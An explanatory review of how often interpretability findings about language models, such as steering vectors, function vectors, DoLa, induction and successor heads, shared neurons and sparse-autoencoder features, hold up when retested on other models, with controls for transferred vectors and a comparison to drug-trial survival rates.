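A map with enough freedom can produce an effect that the source model never contained. Suppose a researcher fits an affine map, the kind Bello and colleagues used, on only 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Each activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries. With more entries than prompts, some map will almost certainly send every activation exactly to the large model's activation on the same prompt. This would be true even if the small model were untrained and its activations were noise. The steering vector is a difference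 between averages, so

*A* × (difference in the small model) = difference in the large model

The "moved" vector is then the large model's own steering vector. It will work on new prompts too, so testing it on them won't expose the problem. Fitting the map on a large amount of unrelated text avoids this problem. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who also moved steering vectors between language models, trained their maps on the same data they took the vectors from. Oozeer's group relied mainly on non-linear maps, and their results with affine ones were mixed or negative. Reusing the data and relying on non-linear maps both make it harder to tell what came from the source model.

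In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) matched the internal states of Pythia models from 31M to 410M parameters. They trained a map to find the part of the activations that holds the algorithm's key variable, swapped that part between sentences, and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm's would. With a non-linear map, the match was perfect even in untrained models, which can't do the task. A linear map came close only in the fully trained 410M model. These maps link a model to an algorithm rather than to another model, but a non-linear map between two models could mislead in the same way.

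In image models, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (*Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, 2025) successfully connected classifiers to networks trained on entirely different tasks, and even to clustered random noise. If each cluster stands for one class, the connecting map only has to send the cluster to a place the classifier already associates with that class. In response, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a stricter test that also takes into account which input changes each model ignores.

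### Controls for a transfer

The controls in the fialuridine study have rough equivalents for a moved vector.

| Control | What it checks | Closest part of the fialuridine study |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors sent through the same map | Whether any push of that size has the effect | Mice given the solvent without the drug |
| A vector for an unrelated behaviour | Whether the map gives every vector the same effect | Mice given sofosbuvir |
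| A map fitted from an untrained source model | Whether the map learned the effect by itself | Mice without human liver cells |
| The target's own vector | How large the effect should be | The patients in the 1993 trial |

The unrelated vector would reveal a problem like the leftover offset in Bello and colleagues' formula. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using the untrained source to measure unwanted learning by the map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a map fitted on shuffled pairs of concepts. It also restricts the real map to a rotation and tests it on concepts not used to fit it, which leaves little room for the map to add anything of its own.

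If a transfer passes these controls, the two models represent something along matching directions, and the target's later layers respond to it much as the source's do. The models may still compute it differently in their earlier layers, and the target may not use that direction without steering. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which studies patching within one model, argues that a small shift in probabilities shows only that a patch affects the model. A patch should change the model's most probable answer to show that a computation has moved.

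A researcher could apply that standard to IOI. They would run the sentence through Pythia-160M twice, once with John giving the drink and once with Mary giving it, and take the difference between the activations at the last token. This difference vector should come from a layer before the name-mover heads, since a later one might already contain the answer. They would then move the vector into Pythia-410M through a map fitted on ordinary text. If the larger model's answer switches from "Mary" to "John", and the control vectors don't have this effect, the two models represent the choice of name in compatible ways. The researcher would still have to ablate the S-inhibition heads in the larger model to find out whether they produce that signal there.

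## How often findings survive

Nobody appears to have surveyed systematically how often interpretability findings hold up in other models. When Barez and colleagues weigh the evidence for universality in their survey, they give no rate. So there is no single survival rate to quote. There are only separate retests, some on dozens of models and some on one or two, and they judge success by four different standards:

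- **Present.** Another model has a component that behaves in the same way.
- **Same role.** The component does the same job within the same larger computation.
- **Same causal effect.** Intervening on it changes behaviour as it did in the first model.
- **Useful in practice.** A method built on the finding improves results in the new model.

Reported survival runs from zero to 100 per cent, and much of that spread comes from the choice of standard.

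### Three steering methods in up to 36 models

The largest retest, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), ran three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on only a handful of models.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final conversion into token scores to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, discards unlikely tokens and scores the rest by

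score = log(probability at the final layer ÷ probability at the earlier layer)

A token that gains probability in the later layers scores higher than one that was probable throughout. The reasoning is that later layers add factual knowledge, so the tokens they promote are more likely to be true.

The DoLa paper reported results only for Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, using two benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite plausible but false answers, and FACTOR measures whether a model prefers the factual continuation of a news text. The table shows the change in percentage points with DoLa.

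| Model | TruthfulQA, right answer ranked first | TruthfulQA, probability on right answers | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | +6 | +11 | +5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +3 | +15 | −3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | −2 | −7 | −1 |
| Llama 2 70B | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | −5 | −17 | 0 |

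The method was developed on Llama 1, so that model's clear improvement on TruthfulQA isn't a new test. Of the other nine models, only Pythia improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and it got worse on FACTOR, so none improved clearly on both benchmarks. These are the best results from a search over settings for each model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why so few models improved.

Even the original gain was too high, because DoLa added up raw scores without first converting them to probabilities, which can favour an answer based on its length. When Da Silva and colleagues corrected this, Llama 1's gain in the probability assigned to right answers fell from 23 points to 11.

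They blame DoLa's failure on its assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. When they plotted the probabilities of right and wrong answers across layers, both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an early one therefore does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The other two methods compress worked examples into a vector. To make a function vector, a researcher:

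1. gives the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and averages each attention head's output;
2. ranks the heads by how well their average output restores the right answer on prompts whose examples have scrambled answers;
3. adds up the averages of the top *n* heads to get a vector *v*;
4. runs the model on a prompt without examples, adding *λ* × *v* to the residual stream at one layer, where *λ* sets the strength.

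A task vector is simpler. The researcher copies the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with five examples, then uses the copy to overwrite the residual stream at the same layer on a prompt with no examples.

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: opposites, past tenses, capital cities, and translation into and out of English for four languages. They compared the model's accuracy with each vector to its accuracy when given five examples. The next table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

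| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The survival rate of function vectors in one set of experiments therefore ranges from 12 to 76 per cent. The "best settings" row also overstates survival, because some of its scores must have been high by chance. The search tried eight values of *n* and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model, and kept the highest score on 50 test words.

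Function vectors are based on the idea that a few attention heads carry the task, which didn't always hold either. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had little effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also needed more heads than the other tasks. Function vectors worked better in models with further training after pretraining, but task vectors worked worse. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, the only encouraging result for larger models.

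Da Silva and colleagues couldn't find out why similar models differ so much. They suspected the second stage of pretraining that many recent models go through, but OLMo's layer-by-layer predictions looked the same before and after it. They also found no pattern in the number of layers or heads, the vocabulary, the context length or other design details. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained to imitate another model and behaved unlike the rest. The training data may explain the differences, but this is only a guess because they lacked the resources for a controlled comparison. The DataDecide models would allow such a comparison at small sizes.

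Yin and Steinhardt had more success with function vectors. In most of their 12 models, the vector restored most of the lost accuracy, with Pythia-2.8B as the exception. But their prompts still contained examples with shuffled answers, which showed the model the format and kind of answer required. Da Silva and colleagues gave the model no examples at all, which is a harder test and closer to how someone would want to use the method.

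Ordinary steering vectors can instead be unreliable from one input to the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed them for 40 datasets in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. Within a dataset, though, the effect varied widely, and for several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some of this variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. Two models are too few to show that the choice of model hardly matters, but the results mean that a retest on one behaviour is weak evidence about others.

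Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), looked for ways to tell in advance which vectors will work, using 36 of these behaviours in the same Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for desired and undesired answers were well separated along the vector. Both properties take little compute to measure in a new model before anyone steers it. Whether they would predict failures like those in *Steering off Course* is untested, since Braun used one model and a different kind of vector.

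### Attention heads with a simple job

Findings about some attention heads survive much more often. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) searched many models for successor heads, which promote the next item in a series. Their test, which uses only the weights, passes a token through the embedding, the first MLP and one head, then checks whether the next item in the series gets a higher score than every other item. They count a head as a successor head if it passes this test on more than half of the tokens in eight series, including numbers, days, months and letters.

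Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But they describe GPT-2 Large as a randomly selected model without a successor head, so presumably other models lacked one too. Chance is unlikely to explain the successes, because the right item has to outscore up to 199 others, and having more heads barely improves those odds. However, numerals make up about two thirds of the listed tokens, so where a tokenizer keeps them whole, a head could pass by handling numerals alone. Separate scores for each series, which they give for three models, are a better guide.

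The causal evidence for successor heads is narrower than the evidence that they exist. In Pythia-1.4B, the successor head contributed more to the right answer than any other head on all 64 numbered lists in the study. The same head also completes acronyms, so its name describes only part of what it does. A successor head's score in another model does not show whether that head completes acronyms too.

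Induction heads are just as widespread, but the larger role that Olsson and colleagues proposed for them in in-context learning has held up less well. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, the heads that score highest in step 2 of the method above. In all 12 models, ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples more than ablating induction heads did. The gap was small at 70 million parameters and grew with model size.

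Induction heads and function-vector heads are related, which may have misled earlier researchers. Seven of the 12 models had no head in the top 2 per cent for both scores, and the others had an overlap of 5 to 15 per cent. Yet function-vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Ablating induction heads without sparing the function-vector heads among them made induction look more important than it was. In Pythia, many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Induction scores rose near step 1,000 and function-vector scores near step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector head become an induction head.

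### Neurons and features

A neuron, one unit inside an MLP, is a simpler component than an attention head, but few neurons recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. Searching so many candidates produces high correlations by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

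excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons)

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 per cent, had an excess above 0.5. The share was also about 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. The shared neurons were unusually easy to interpret. One fired when the previous token contained a comma.

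Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) retested GPT-2 small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* and found a similar figure. Comparing two models at a time and requiring an excess above 0.5, they counted 5.7 per cent of neurons as shared three quarters of the way through training. A cut-off of 0.4 gave 11.3 per cent, and 0.6 gave 2.4 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the shared neurons were still shared at the next checkpoint. But both teams used the same five GPT-2 small training runs, so the retest adds no new models.

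Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the shared neurons changed predictions substantially, while ablating all the others hardly changed them. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small can do without about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The comparison needs repeating with equal numbers of shared and other neurons from the same layers.

One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so matching neurons may be the wrong test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and these features tend to have clearer meanings than neurons do. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of models by matching each feature in one with the feature in the other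 whose activity correlated with it most. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features shared one partner.

This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs, and only 7 per cent for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. These figures don't measure how often features survive, because the filters remove features for reasons unrelated to whether they recur, and the two Llama dictionaries differed in size and type. Dictionaries trained separately on the same model also differ, so a feature may be missing because of the dictionary rather than the model.

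For the remaining pairs, Lan and colleagues tested whether the features were arranged similarly in the two models. Middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70 on a measure of how well the two sets of features line up after linear transformations, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. They scored only 0.195 on a stricter measure, which compares the distances between features. Groups of related features usually matched too, but features for countries, which lined up well between two Pythia sizes, did not score significantly above chance between two generations of Gemma (p = 0.07). In the main comparison, both models in each pair came from the same developer and shared a tokenizer, so the study doesn't test whether features match across unrelated model families.

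### Multiple-choice questions from Chinchilla onwards

Most findings are made in a small model first and then tested in larger ones. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues started with a large model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of a multiple-choice question to the label of the right option and output that label. DeepMind has not released Chinchilla's weights, so outsiders can only look for the same mechanism in other models.

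*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) makes the closest comparison, describing "decision heads" in four model families that attend to an option's content instead of its label. These resemble a different part of the Chinchilla circuit, the content-gatherer heads, which Lieberum and colleagues had analysed only in a preliminary way. The content-gatherer heads, the least-studied part of the circuit, therefore probably have a counterpart in those families, but the best-studied part has no confirmed one. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also found that a small set of specialised components selects and then promotes the answer symbol. This supports a similar division of labour but doesn't show that the heads match.

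### The tally

The table groups the main retests by the standard they used. "Same study" means the people who proposed the claim also tested it on the other models.

| Claim | First found in | Tested on | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present** | | | |
| Induction heads exist | Two-layer models | 34 transformers (Olsson and colleagues) | Those with more than one layer |
| Successor heads exist | GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, 31M to 12B (Gould and colleagues) | All three families, but not GPT-2 Large |
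| Previous-token heads form near step 1,000 | Same study | Four Pythia sizes, nine seeds each (Trott) | All four sizes |
| A given neuron has a match under another seed | Same study | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M (Gurnee and colleagues) | 1.3% to 4.2% of neurons |
| A given feature has a clean match | Same study | Pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models (Lan and colleagues) | About 20% of pairs kept; 7% for Llama |
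| **Same role** | | | |
| Three steps of indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia sizes (Tigges and colleagues) | 5 of 5 |
| Heads that gather the content of an answer | Chinchilla 70B | Four families (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*) | Similar heads in all four |
| **Same causal effect** | | | |
| Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples | Same study | 12 models, three families (Yin and Steinhardt) | 12 of 12 |
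| Induction heads drive learning from examples | Small models | The same 12 models | None above 1B |
| Eight heads make a model follow a user's hint | Same study | Five models (Gupta and colleagues) | 3 of 5 |
| Heads that read the starting year in the greater-than task | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, OLMoE (Xu) | 1 of 3 clearly |
| **Useful in practice** | | | |
| Function vectors replace worked examples | A few models | 36 models, 14 families (Da Silva and colleagues) | 20% of combinations, or 52% with tuning |
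| Task vectors replace worked examples | A few models | Most of the same models | 35% of combinations |
| DoLa makes answers more factual | Llama 1 | Nine other models | 0 of 9 on both benchmarks |

For function and task vectors, passing means recovering at least 90 per cent of the accuracy with five examples.

### Whether simple components survive best

At first sight, simple components that act on single tokens survive best. Induction, previous-token and successor heads appear nearly everywhere, while steering methods often fail. Makou and colleagues found some support for this pattern within single models. In the copying circuits they studied, the odds of belonging to the core shared across all word frequencies were 4 to 14 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern belonged to that core.

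However, researchers have mostly tested components by the lowest standard, whether they exist, and steering methods by the highest, whether they improve a benchmark. Components would therefore survive more often even if simplicity made no difference. The choice of standard can matter a lot: in Xun's study of six Pythia sizes, probes could read a variable almost perfectly along directions that were nearly useless for steering.

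There are also counterexamples for each kind of finding:

- **Simple components can fail.** Few individual neurons recur even when only the seed changes.
- **Whole circuits can survive.** *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated part of its tests on Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen models. All four had induction heads that improved with context and other heads that tracked which context applied. Ablating the second kind impaired the first, and the study used random heads as a control.
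- **Exact positions can survive.** Gupta and colleagues' main hint-following head in Llama 3.1 8B is head 24 of layer 17. Sun and colleagues (2026) found their main head for persuasion at the same position in the older Llama 3 8B.
- **Steering can work widely.** Lan and colleagues cite a study by Arditi and colleagues in which vectors controlled refusal in 13 models.

The matching position in Llama probably has a simple cause, which may be that the later model inherited weights from the earlier one. Head numbers are arbitrary, so two unrelated models with 1,024 heads would agree about once in 1,024 cases. If the weights were inherited, the match reflects the models' shared history and isn't evidence about independent training runs.

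A claim's wording seems to predict its survival better than the complexity of what it describes. The hierarchical circuit and the steps of indirect object identification both passed tests that selected heads by function in each new model. The neuron studies instead required a particular partner for each unit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows the difference within one model, Gemma. When the task changed from abstract rules to letter sequences, the circuit kept its three stages and the leading head in two of them, but the third stage used different heads.

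This pattern arises partly because looser descriptions are easier to satisfy. It is still useful when the loose claim has to pass a causal test with a random baseline, as the hierarchical circuit did. But a functional description doesn't guarantee that a finding will survive, since induction heads failed to explain learning from examples in larger models.

### The missing denominator

Averaging the table's last column would be a mistake, because nobody knows how many findings it leaves out. Suppose researchers retest 20 of 100 published findings, and 15 hold. If 14 of the 15 successes are published but only 2 of the 5 failures are, the published success rate will be 14 out of 16, or 88 per cent. The true rate among the retested findings is 75 per cent. Among all 100, it could be anything from 15 to 95 per cent, since nobody has checked the other 80.

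No one knows how often failures in interpretability research go unpublished, but the field has conditions that could allow it. Da Silva and colleagues complain that much of the research behind steering methods circulates in blog posts, with exciting results and little formal evaluation. The choice of which findings to retest also biases the observed survival rate, and the bias could go either way. Researchers retest induction heads because they are famous and easy to score, but they may retest a steering method because they doubt it.

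Who does the testing also matters. Claims about heads or circuits mostly passed when their own proposers tested them on several models, with Gupta and colleagues' three out of five as the weakest result. Of the claims that another team tested, only the steps of indirect object identification passed cleanly. The independent teams also tended to set harder tests, and there are too few cases to separate the two effects. Still, a replication in the original paper's appendix deserves less weight than one by people with nothing invested in the result.

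Of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, seven are Pythia models of different sizes, four are GPT-2 sizes, and one is from a third family. "12 of 12" therefore overstates the evidence, which is closer to three independent tests than to twelve.

### Why medicine's survival rate is different

Medicine comes closer to measuring what share of findings survive. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), writing in *PLOS Biology*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 therapies tested in animals for 54 human diseases, and counted how many therapies reached each later stage.

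| Stage | Share of therapies | Median time from animal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Any study in humans | 50% | 5 years |
| Randomised controlled trial | 40% | 7 years |
| Regulatory approval | 5% | 10 years |

The 5 per cent is the share of therapies that were approved, not the share of animal results that turned out to be true. A therapy can remain unapproved because a company runs out of money, a rival drug works better or the trial is still running. Ineichen and colleagues measured agreement separately and found that positive results in animals matched positive results in human studies 86 per cent of the time. That figure covers only therapies with results in both, much as Olson and colleagues' 71 per cent covers only toxic effects already seen in people. The success rate for the same set of therapies can therefore look low or high, depending on whether one counts approvals or matching results.

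The interpretability tally mostly resembles the 86 per cent figure, because it counts agreement among findings that someone chose to retest. It has no equivalent of the 5 per cent. A retest on another public model can take hours instead of years and needs no regulator, so when a finding hasn't been retested, the usual reason is neglect. *Steering off Course* comes nearest to an approval rate because it tests whether methods work well enough to use, but it covers only three methods, all of them already popular. A true equivalent would take every mechanism published in a given year and count how many were confirmed by other teams and how many ended up in a working tool.
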